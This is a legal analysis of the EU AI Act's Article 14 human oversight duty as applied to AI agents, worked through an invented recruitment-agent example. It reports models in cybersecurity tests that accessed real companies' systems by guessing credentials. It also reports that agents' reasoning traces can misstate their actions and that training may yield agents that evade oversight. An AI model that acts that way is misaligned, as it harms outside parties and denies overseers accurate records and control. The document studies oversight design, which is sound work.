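# Whether the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement can be met for AI agents that are hard to monitor

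## The law, the agents and what makes them hard to monitor

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 14, on human oversight, requires companies that build AI systems for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through other software, with little human involvement between steps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that already screen job applicants, process refunds and manage infrastructure. Such an agent may take thousands of actions in a working day, while the person responsible for it looks at only a handful. It is an open question whether anyone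 can oversee such an agent in the way Article 14 requires.

### Risk levels and responsible parties

The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, and the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces among them. High-risk uses, such as CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, are lawful only under strict requirements. For limited-risk uses, such as chatbots and content generators, the main duty is openness, for example telling users that AI generated what they see. People may freely use AI in the lowest level, where the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, puts spam filters and AI-powered games.

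Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can qualify as high-risk either through a product covered by the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act or through a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment.

Three parties share responsibility for oversight. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines the first two. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. The third party is the person who watches the system, and the Act gives this person no title. *Article 26*, also as published by the Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence,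 training, authority and support. This report calls such a person an "overseer".

Most of Article 14 concerns design. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. It also lists five abilities the overseer must have, from understanding the system's limits to stopping it. A well-trained and fully authorised overseer can therefore still lack the means to do the job if the provider never built them.

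Many agents run on another company's general-purpose model. Nannini and colleagues point out that this creates two regulated objects, the model and the system around it, each with different duties. A human resources officer may then be overseeing an agent from one firm that runs on a second firm's model, with no direct way to reach the people who trained the model.

### When the duty starts

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) came into force and postponed them. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. The legislators explained in the preamble that the technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities that are to enforce the rules were all late.

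The Omnibus amends Articles 11 and 17 but none of the articles between them, so the wording of Article 14 is unchanged. A company that prepares now is therefore preparing for the final text, unless legislators later amend it.

If a provider placed a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's requirements apply to it only once its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. How long an older agent stays exempt will depend on how heavily its provider updates it.

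Providers and deployers already have a related duty to support the AI literacy of their staff, meaning the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The duty covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it has applied since 2 February 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. For the next year, an employer that uses a recruitment agent must help its staff to understand AI, but has no duty yet under the Act's high-risk rules to have anyone oversee the agent.

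### How an AI agent works

The Act does not define agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives a working description, under which an agent must be able to process input from its environment and use it to take actions that may affect that environment, for instance by issuing function calls. The Commission expects agents typically to contain a general-purpose model and to count as AI systems, so that the existing rules cover them without a separate category, but it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, but the entry places no oversight duty on anyone who builds or uses an agent.

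In an invented example, a large employer buys a recruitment agent from a software company. The software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and a member of the employer's human resources staff is the overseer. Every month the agent handles 3,000 applications and sends 2,700 rejections. It makes about 40 tool calls on each application. A tool call is one action that an agent takes through other software, such as reading a file, sending an email or changing a database. The work is realistic. Nannini and colleagues list screening CVs, ranking candidates, scheduling interviews and drafting rejection emails among the things recruitment agents do, and they class such agents as high-risk under Annex III.

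Suppose someone applies for a job as a warehouse manager. The model inside the agent receives a goal, to decide whether the applicant goes forward and act on that decision, and a list of tools it can use. It first writes a plan to fetch the job requirements, fetch the CV and compare the two. Then it issues a tool call, a short structured request to the applicant database. The database returns the CV, and the software around the model adds it to the text the model is working from. The model then uses the CV to generate its next step.

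Suppose the CV mentions a forklift licence without a date. The agent searches the attachments for a certificate, finds none, queries the employer's records for an earlier application, and lowers the applicant's score. After about 40 calls, it writes and sends a rejection email and closes the file. No person approves any of these steps. The agent's trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results.

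The agent in this episode shows all five features that Nannini and colleagues say distinguish agents. It breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. Agents differ in how much approval they need, and a provider can build one that asks for confirmation before every action.

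For oversight, the agent's changes to the outside world matter most. CV-sorting software that only produces a ranking doesn't affect an applicant until a recruiter reads the ranking and acts on it. The agent sends the email itself, so the email has already arrived by the time a recruiter can review it. The agent also adjusts its later steps to earlier results, which matters nearly as much because an early mistake carries forward. If it fails to find the certificate because the file name is misspelt, it treats the licence as missing in every later step.

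The effects can also reach outside parties. On 18 September 2026, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as part of the test. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported similar incidents, and legal experts now question how far the EU's powers over such models extend. These incidents are evidence that an agent can cross a boundary its developers thought they had set, although they are not failures of oversight under Article 14, because they occurred in developers' own tests rather than in high-risk uses.

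### Four reasons why monitoring is hard

"Hard to monitor" covers four separate problems, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched or make them worse.

Agents often take too many actions, or act too fast, for people to check each one. The recruitment agent makes 120,000 tool calls a month, or one every five seconds over 21 eight-hour working days. If an overseer needed 30 seconds to read and judge each call, the work would take 1,000 hours a month, the full working time of about six people. Checking only the rejections would be more feasible, but one person who did nothing else would have under four minutes for each, and each rejection follows 40 steps. The problem remains even if every call is perfectly recorded and easy to understand. The remedy is to choose which actions people review, and to set limits before the agent acts so that most steps are safe to leave unchecked.

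Volume also affects the overseer's judgement. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system, particularly one that supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. A recruiter who has confirmed 200 sensible rejections in a row has little reason from her own experience to read the next one closely. Where the agent sends the rejections itself, over-reliance takes the less visible form of nobody opening the trace.

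A trace holds only what its designers chose to capture, so some actions never enter the record. If the agent runs a short program that updates 400 applicant files, the trace may contain only one line, recording that the program finished. If the agent hands part of the task to another company's agent, the second agent's steps are in the other company's logs, and Article 26 requires a deployer to keep logs only to the extent that they are under its control. Nannini and colleagues count transparency across such multi-party chains among the compliance problems specific to agents. Extra overseers would not help, because they would have no record of the missing actions to read. Engineers have to capture those actions, preferably in the software that the agent acts on, which gives overseers more to read.

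A complete record can still be unintelligible. The European Commission accepts that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision or took a particular action, and that in hiring, for example, this makes it hard to assess whether someone was treated unfairly. In the example, the trace might contain a score of 42 against a threshold of 60 but no usable explanation of the score. Agents' records are also hard to read because of their length and format. Most recruiters will be unable to follow forty machine-readable requests and replies with whole documents pasted in. The overseer needs the record in a more readable form, such as a display that groups the steps or an explanation that ties the score to passages in the CV. If another AI model writes that explanation, the overseer has to rely on that model too.

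The remaining problem is that a complete, readable record can still mislead. This can happen when the agent's behaviour changes after its assessment. Suppose the recruitment agent keeps notes on past decisions and consults them. In March, a one-year gap in a CV barely affects an applicant's chances. By September, after thousands of notes, the same gap is enough for the agent to reject someone. Each trace looks normal on its own, so a reviewer would notice the change only by comparing September's traces with March's.

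A change of this kind that nobody foresaw when assessing the agent is called behavioural drift, and it can have legal consequences. Article 3 defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider's initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. They base this conclusion on a reading of the Act and of draft standards, not on a court ruling or on tests of agents. It does not apply to agents whose providers can detect and document the drift.

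The record may also misstate what the agent did. A model generates the reasoning text in a trace just as it generates the emails, and nothing guarantees that the text matches the actions. The text may describe a check of the applicant's certificate that does not appear in the list of tool calls, or give the missing licence as the reason for a rejection that was based on the applicant's postcode. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for its results, may produce agents that evade oversight. Reading the trace more closely will not solve this, so someone has to compare the agent's account with evidence that the agent did not write, such as the mail server's log, and rerun old test cases to see whether the agent still handles them the same way.

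## Working out whether the duty applies and who owes it

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so nobody can say who owes oversight of an agent until its provider has classified it. Under Article 6 of the Act, the provider checks whether the agent's intended purpose falls under Annex I or Annex III, and then whether an exception applies. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

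The most detailed guide to these steps is the European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* says they strongly indicate the Commission's likely approach and that national authorities should follow them too. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. There was no sign of that version by 5 December, so details may still change.

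### What the provider intends the agent to do

An agent's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The provider must assess this purpose before the agent goes on the market. The recruitment agent is an easy case because its provider sells it for screening applicants.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. A provider may advertise an agent for any office task, and an employer could then use it to assess CVs. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class by describing the purpose narrowly, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use the agent. The European Commission proposes to judge by the provider's documents as a whole. If they present the agent as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk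 uses, its intended purpose would include those uses and the agent would be high-risk, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A provider whose website shows the agent ranking candidates would not avoid the high-risk class by forbidding recruitment in its terms of service.

This default would cover agents whose providers never considered hiring or credit. Such a provider could object that the Act bases intended purpose on what the provider specifies, and that it specified no such use. The objection has some force, but relying on it would be unwise, since a provider can remove most of the doubt by writing the same clear exclusion into every document and keeping its marketing consistent with it.

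### The two routes into the high-risk class

An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of the listed product laws, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Agents that work only in office software will rarely meet these conditions.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, added three paragraphs that clarify this route. Under them, a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it serves only convenience, automation or similar ends unrelated to safety. An agent that books the cleaning of a lift is therefore not a safety component, but one that decides whether the lift may keep running after a brake warning could be. The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on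 the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) in May 2026, before legislators adopted these paragraphs in June, so manufacturers should check the draft against the final law.

Annex III, which matters more for agents, is an exhaustive list of specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The recruitment agent does both when it scores an applicant at 42 against a threshold of 60 and sends a rejection. An agent that only drew up a shortlist would also be covered, because the European Commission considers it enough that a system appreciably influences the decision.

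In the Commission's view, the agent stays in the high-risk class even if a recruiter takes the final decision, because human involvement cannot change the purpose for which the provider intends the system. One of the draft's examples is a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters, who remain free to override it. The tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. If human involvement took a system out of the high-risk class, a provider could escape the Act's human oversight requirement by promising that a person would oversee the system.

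### The exception, and why profiling defeats it

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do not materially influence decisions. To qualify, a system must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
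- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

The provider makes this judgement itself, but the European Commission insists on a narrow reading. In hiring, the Commission's examples of narrow procedural tasks include scheduling interviews, acknowledging applications, and checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register. Scoring or ranking applicants goes beyond this. A specific recommendation about a case is too decisive to count as preparation.

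Many of the recruitment agent's tasks, such as fetching files and sending emails, are harmless in themselves. Its provider might therefore split it into three agents, one each for fetching files, scoring candidates and sending emails, and claim the exception for the first and last. The Commission's draft does not allow this. It treats linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system, so even parts that would qualify alone lose the exception. A component keeps it only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision about an individual. An agent that books interviews after recruiters have chosen the candidates could pass this test, but the agent that sends out the scorer's rejections probably could not.

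An AI system that profiles people cannot use the exception. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve judging them or predicting anything about them. The recruitment agent uses personal data from a CV to judge how well the applicant would do the job, so it would remain high-risk even if its provider could show that the scoring was only preparation.

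The profiling rule can also apply to tools that employers use on their own staff. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from past hiring decisions. That function might fit the exception, but the system doesn't qualify because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Point 4(b) of Annex III separately covers systems that monitor or evaluate workers' performance. An employer that uses AI to measure how well its overseers do their job may therefore have a second high-risk system, which also needs an overseer.

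A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before the agent goes on the market and register the agent in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but simplified it. The Commission encourages deployers to look up the entry before they buy. An authority that disagrees with the provider can order it to comply with the high-risk rules, and can fine it if it misclassified the agent to avoid them.

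### Coding and customer-service agents

A coding agent writes, tests and changes software. A customer-service agent answers questions and handles refunds. Annex III lists neither activity, so both agents stay outside the high-risk class as long as their providers' documents describe only those uses. Adding a small function can make either one high-risk. The cases below are invented, and the answers follow from the European Commission's draft.

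| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent fixes bugs and runs tests | No | Annex III lists no such use |
| A coding agent assigns bugs to programmers according to their past speed | Yes | Point 4(b) covers allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour |
| A shop's agent refunds a damaged kettle | No | Annex III lists no such use |
| A shop's agent infers anger from the words a customer types | No | The words are not biometric data |
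| A shop's agent infers anger from a caller's voice | Yes | Point 1(c) covers emotion recognition, and a voice can supply biometric data |
| A telephone company's agent scores a caller's payment history before offering a contract | Yes | Point 5(b) covers credit scoring, and telecommunications count as an essential service |

The Commission discusses two chatbots for public officials who decide on benefits. The one that answers factual questions, such as an applicant's age, can use the exception, but the one that answers legal questions about whether the individual applicant qualifies is high-risk. A single agent built on a general-purpose model could easily do both in one conversation. Unless the provider can restrict the agent to factual answers and consistently describes it that way, it would be safer to treat the agent as high-risk from the start.

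### What the provider and the deployer each owe

Once an agent is high-risk, Article 16 makes the provider responsible for its compliance with the Act's design requirements, including Article 14. Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. Besides assigning an overseer and keeping logs, the employer in the example must monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them. If the employer has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the agent's use and inform the provider and the authorities.

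It is less clear whether the deployer must carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies. When Gardhouse and colleagues outline their argument on oversight, they say the Act places obligations on system providers and model providers, but they don't mention deployers. A deployer could take this to mean that the provider's measures are only advice.

The wording of Article 26, as the European Commission publishes it, suggests that deployers must implement the oversight measures the provider specifies. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions, and Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in those instructions. Article 26(2) also requires deployers to assign an overseer. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing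 the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That freedom would make little sense if the deployer could decline to implement those measures.

The weaker reading has some support, because no sentence in Article 26 states that deployers shall implement the measures. The duty therefore depends heavily on how the provider writes the instructions. If the provider leaves a measure out or calls it optional, the deployer still has to appoint a competent overseer and monitor the agent, but has no specific measure it must follow.

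If the instructions for the recruitment agent require a person to confirm every rejection within five points of the threshold, the employer may decide who does this, when and with what software, but it may not let those rejections go out unconfirmed. A provider could abuse this arrangement by prescribing more checking than any customer can manage. Gardhouse and colleagues cite American experience in which software providers sometimes shifted risk management onto users, and they warn that this weakens risk management when the users lack practical control. An employer should therefore work out what staffing the instructions require before signing the contract.

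### How a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer that changes an agent can take on the provider's duties as well. According to the European Commission, a deployer becomes a provider under Article 25(1) in three cases: it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

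An employment agency that puts its own brand on the recruitment agent falls under the rule on trademarks. An employer that gives the agent a new power, such as withdrawing job offers, may have substantially modified it if the provider's assessment did not cover that power. The rule on substantial modification is difficult to apply to behavioural drift, because it is hard to say that the employer modified the agent if the agent's own notes changed how it treats gaps in a CV.

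Changing the purpose is the easiest of the three to do by accident. Suppose a company uses a general office agent whose provider consistently excludes recruitment from its intended uses. A manager connects the agent to the mailbox for job applications and types an instruction to reject the weak candidates. The company has arguably become the provider of a high-risk system, and would then have to design oversight under Article 14 for software it did not write. It is uncertain whether a typed instruction and a mailbox connection are enough to make the company a provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point.

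Under the version of the Omnibus that the European Parliament and Council adopted, the amended Article 25(2) then requires the original provider to share sufficient technical documentation with the new provider, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

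Under this exemption and the draft guidelines, the statement that keeps a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk class probably also frees its provider from having to help anyone who ignores the statement. The company in the example would then owe all the provider duties but have no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to meet them. It would do better to buy an agent that the provider sells for use in hiring.

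### What the supplier of the model must disclose

The software company behind the recruitment agent is in a similar position towards the firm that supplies its model, because it has to design the oversight but did not train the model. Under Article 53, suppliers of general-purpose models must give the companies that build on them documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Suppliers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

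That minimum list does not cover how far the model's reasoning text reflects what the model actually does, although an overseer who reads traces needs to know this. For such information, the provider has to rely on Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release their models under an open licence. A small software company may still struggle to get useful terms from a large model developer.

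Even a generous agreement can only cover what the model supplier knows. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a supplier cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting. The supplier of the recruitment agent's model could disclose everything it knows without knowing that the agent misses certificates with misspelt file names. The provider and the deployer have to find that out by testing and watching the agent. The deployer has less information to work from, because the documentation under Article 53 goes to the provider and not to the deployer.

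### Research, and agents outside the high-risk class

The Act exempts two kinds of research. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university that builds a hiring agent only to study bias is exempt, but loses the exemption if its personnel office starts using the agent to fill posts. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The software company may therefore test its recruitment agent on invented applications without an Article 14 overseer. It may test the agent on real applicants at a partner company before launch only under Article 60, which requires a testing plan and further safeguards.

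The text of Article 2(8) does not settle whether the exemption still covers a laboratory test that escapes containment. The cybersecurity tests in which models reached real companies' systems were meant to stay contained, so nobody had planned them as real-world testing. The developers could argue that the exemption still covers these tests, while the affected companies could reply that the tests had real effects on them.

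Agents outside the high-risk class remain subject to the Act's prohibitions and its rule on AI literacy. Their providers must also make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission issued guidelines explaining it two weeks earlier (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). If the agent runs on one of the most capable models, the model's supplier must assess systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, lists loss of control among these risks and calls for suppliers to evaluate models with tools attached.

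Other laws apply however the agent is classified. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can demand that a human review it. This already protects applicants whom the recruitment agent rejects, almost a year before Article 14 applies. But the human reviews only individual decisions, after they are made, and only if the applicant asks.

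Even that right will seldom apply to a coding agent, because it rarely makes decisions about a person. If a company connects such an agent to its live customer database, the Act does not require the company to appoint someone who watches the agent or can stop it.

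## Deciding what effective oversight requires

The provider of a high-risk agent must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, but the Act does not define "effectively". The meaning has to come from the first four paragraphs of Article 14, which set a standard, give its purpose, offer a choice of measures and list what an overseer must be able to do.

Article 14(1), in the consolidated text published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use", with the help of suitable interface tools. Good test results before launch are therefore not enough. The human resources officer who oversees the recruitment agent needs a way to follow and control it on an ordinary working day, months after her employer bought it.

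Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The recruitment agent's main risk is rejecting people unfairly, for instance because of their sex or ethnic origin. An officer who checks only that the emails go out on time is not overseeing that risk. Article 14(2) also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a manager using the agent to decide which current staff to dismiss.

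Article 14(3) leaves the choice of measures to the provider. The provider of the recruitment agent could program it to hold back every rejection within five points of the threshold, instruct the employer to have a recruiter read a sample of rejections each week, or do both.

### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists five things that a system's design must enable an overseer to do. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) compares this list with its own conditions for effective oversight, which include the power to influence the system, access to the relevant knowledge, and intentions that fit the role. Most of the list concerns knowledge and power. One item, awareness of automation bias, also relates to intentions, because a reviewer who is used to agreeing may stop looking for mistakes.

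The overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation for anomalies. The officer needs to know that the agent misses certificates with misspelt file names, but not how the model calculates. She also needs to notice if the share of applicants it rejects jumps from its usual 90% to 97% in a week, which a screen that lists only finished cases would not show her.

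The officer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because someone can know about the bias and still give in to it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that Article 14 places the duty to enable this awareness only on providers, although legislators had discussed making deployers responsible for much of the oversight. The provider of the recruitment agent can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many rejections the officer has to review in an hour.

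The officer needs more than the score to interpret the output correctly. If an applicant scores 42 against a threshold of 60, she has to know whether the score measures how well the CV matches the job requirements or predicts how well the applicant would perform. She also has to be able to find out that the missing forklift licence lowered the score by 20 points. The Act does not settle whether each of the agent's 40 tool calls is an "output" that she must be able to interpret. A rejection clearly is one, and a database search that changes nothing probably is not. A call that overwrites an applicant's file affects that person, so it is safer to treat it as an output.

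The overseer must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The officer could keep an applicant with an unusual career out of the automated process, turn a rejection into an interview, or reopen a case after the email has gone out. She needs the authority to do these things as well as the technical means. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) how operators hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. It also cites the algorithm that England's exams regulator used in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how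 the algorithm was applied.

Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state". To halt safely when the officer stops it halfway through a batch, the recruitment agent should send no further rejections and return the unfinished applications to a recruiter's queue, so that those applicants still get an answer.

### How much the qualifiers soften the duty

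Three phrases in Article 14 adjust these duties, and each applies to a different part of the text.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. This can raise the standard as well as lower it. An agent that sends rejections itself needs stronger measures than one that drafts them for a recruiter to send. A provider that gives its agent more autonomy therefore has to supply more oversight, even though the added autonomy makes oversight harder.

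The phrase "when technically feasible" applies only to the measures that the provider builds into the system. If nobody can make the recruitment agent explain its scores reliably, the provider does not have to build in such an explanation, but it must still make oversight effective by other means, such as by instructing the employer to have a recruiter assess every borderline applicant afresh. If no combination of measures works, the phrase does not excuse the provider, because Article 14(1) contains no exception for technical difficulty. Courts have not tested this reading, since Article 14 does not apply yet.

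The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the five abilities, and Nannini and colleagues conclude from it that the Act does not require a person to intervene before every decision. The oversight required depends on the provider's risk assessment. If the remaining risk of an action is acceptable without prior approval, nobody has to approve it. If an action is irreversible or affects fundamental rights so seriously that the remaining risk is unacceptable, reviewing it afterwards is not enough.

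Providers would have a weak case for using this last phrase to save money, because Article 14(3) ties the measures to risk, autonomy and context, and does not mention cost. Their case would be that oversight is a disproportionate burden. Gardhouse and colleagues note that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works on its own. This argument would be particularly weak for a stop function in a recruitment agent, because the function costs little compared with the harm of a faulty agent rejecting thousands of people.

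### Every action, or enough to limit the risk

Article 14 refers to a system's "operation" and its "relevant" capacities, and its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risk. It does not state that anyone must understand every action. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14(5) forbids deployers to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This supports reading Article 14 as not requiring people to understand every action, because legislators wrote a duty to confirm every result into the text where they wanted one, and did so for only one kind of system.

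Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR. They read Article 22 as requiring a person to take part in the decision, but Article 14 as allowing an overseer to intervene without taking part in each one. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal study of penalties and AI oversight, likewise reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present.

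The phrase "in any particular situation" supports a stricter reading. The officer cannot override a rejection she knows nothing about. If she opens 50 of the month's 2,700 rejections, she may not have been able to override the other 2,650. The provider can reply that its duty is to enable her, and that she could have opened any of them. That reply is convincing only if something helps her find the cases that need attention, such as a flag on every rejection that rests on a missing document.

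Compliance also depends on whether oversight has to work or only has to be possible. The EDPS, which says it is not interpreting the law, calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Nannini and colleagues likewise argue that designing a system for oversight is not enough if nobody oversees it during use. The Act's wording is closer to requiring only that oversight be possible, since the system must be one that people "can" oversee. But it adds "effectively", and it is hard to call oversight effective if a trained person with a normal workload could never carry it out.

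On the most defensible reading, the overseer must understand enough to prevent or minimise the risks in Article 14(2), and must be able to examine any single action when there is reason to. Nobody has to read every tool call the recruitment agent makes, because most cannot harm anyone by themselves. But monthly statistics would not be enough, because a low average error rate does not help a person who is unfairly rejected.

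### Three answers on whether agents can comply

Legal scholars and philosophers disagree about whether agents can meet even this more moderate standard.

Nannini and colleagues give the strictest answer, that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot comply. They argue that the conformity assessment, in which the provider shows before launch that the system meets the Act's requirements, covers only the behaviour the provider examined. If the agent's behaviour later changes and nobody can detect the change, the provider can no longer show that the agent stays within the limits it assessed, and therefore that oversight, accuracy and logging still meet the requirements.

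Not every change has this effect. An agent that chooses among documented tools, or adapts to information within a single session, is behaving as planned if the provider tested and documented that behavior. An agent whose model keeps training on new data after launch may need a new assessment. The hardest case is unplanned change, for example through a memory that carries over between sessions, such as the recruitment agent's notes on past decisions. Its provider could avoid the conclusion by keeping dated copies of the notes and checking regularly whether they have changed the agent's decisions.

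The argument is persuasive because the provider has to demonstrate compliance, so uncertainty counts against the provider. How many agents the argument excludes depends on what counts as "untraceable", and the Act sets no threshold. Nannini and colleagues believe that no one has yet published suitable methods for evaluating drift in systems of several cooperating agents. If they are right, the argument excludes many such systems for now.

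Their paper is out of date on one point. In April 2026 they wrote that the essential requirements were "already binding" and called this "the current legal position", but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed Article 14. Until December 2027, it does not stop a provider from selling a recruitment agent with untraceable drift. The postponement doesn't affect their reasoning about what Article 14 will require, because its wording has not changed.

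Gardhouse and colleagues think the difficulty lies in Article 14(4)'s list of abilities itself, because it assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse what it does. But agents may work at superhuman speed, interact with other agents and reason in ways that people do not understand well. An emergency stop triggered by certain events works only if someone foresaw those events, and an agent's actions can be undone only if there is a safe earlier state to return to. The Act adds to the difficulty by requiring only limited disclosure from model suppliers.

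This is a serious problem for an agent that takes irreversible actions in situations nobody anticipated, but it does not show that agents in general fall short. Article 14(4)(d) joins "disregard, override or reverse" with "or", so a provider can arguably comply by letting the officer override a rejection before it goes out, even though nobody can unsend the email afterwards. Article 14 also does not contain the words "real time". Holding rejection emails for a day would barely inconvenience the employer and would give the officer time to act. The objection is much stronger for an agent that balances an electricity grid, because a day's delay would make it useless.

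Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, are more optimistic about the law. They agree that approving individual actions defeats the purpose of an agent and that reviewing overall patterns can come too late. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and declines low-priority requests. Each refusal may be defensible, yet together they could leave a student without supervision. They propose that people set limits before the agent acts, in the form of rules, permissions and conditions for handing a case to a person. For instance, the recruitment agent might have to refer an applicant to a recruiter whenever a required document seems to be missing.

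They argue that this approach is compatible with Article 14 under three conditions, which they match to the listed abilities:

- People can compare what the agent did with the limits, which serves monitoring.
- People can express the limits as reasons that the agent can apply, which helps them interpret its output.
- People can revise the limits and software enforces them, which supports overriding and stopping.

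Their comparison leaves out awareness of automation bias, although an officer can come to trust a set of limits as uncritically as she might trust a score. They acknowledge that documented limits and regular inspections can become a ritual that satisfies a checklist without controlling anything. Their account describes a single person supervising an agent, and they say it needs further work before it covers an institution, such as the employer in the example. Above all, they think deployed agents do not currently meet their conditions in any demanding sense. They conclude that if advance limits are necessary for effective oversight and those conditions cannot be met, organisations should defer high-risk deployments until the conditions can be met.

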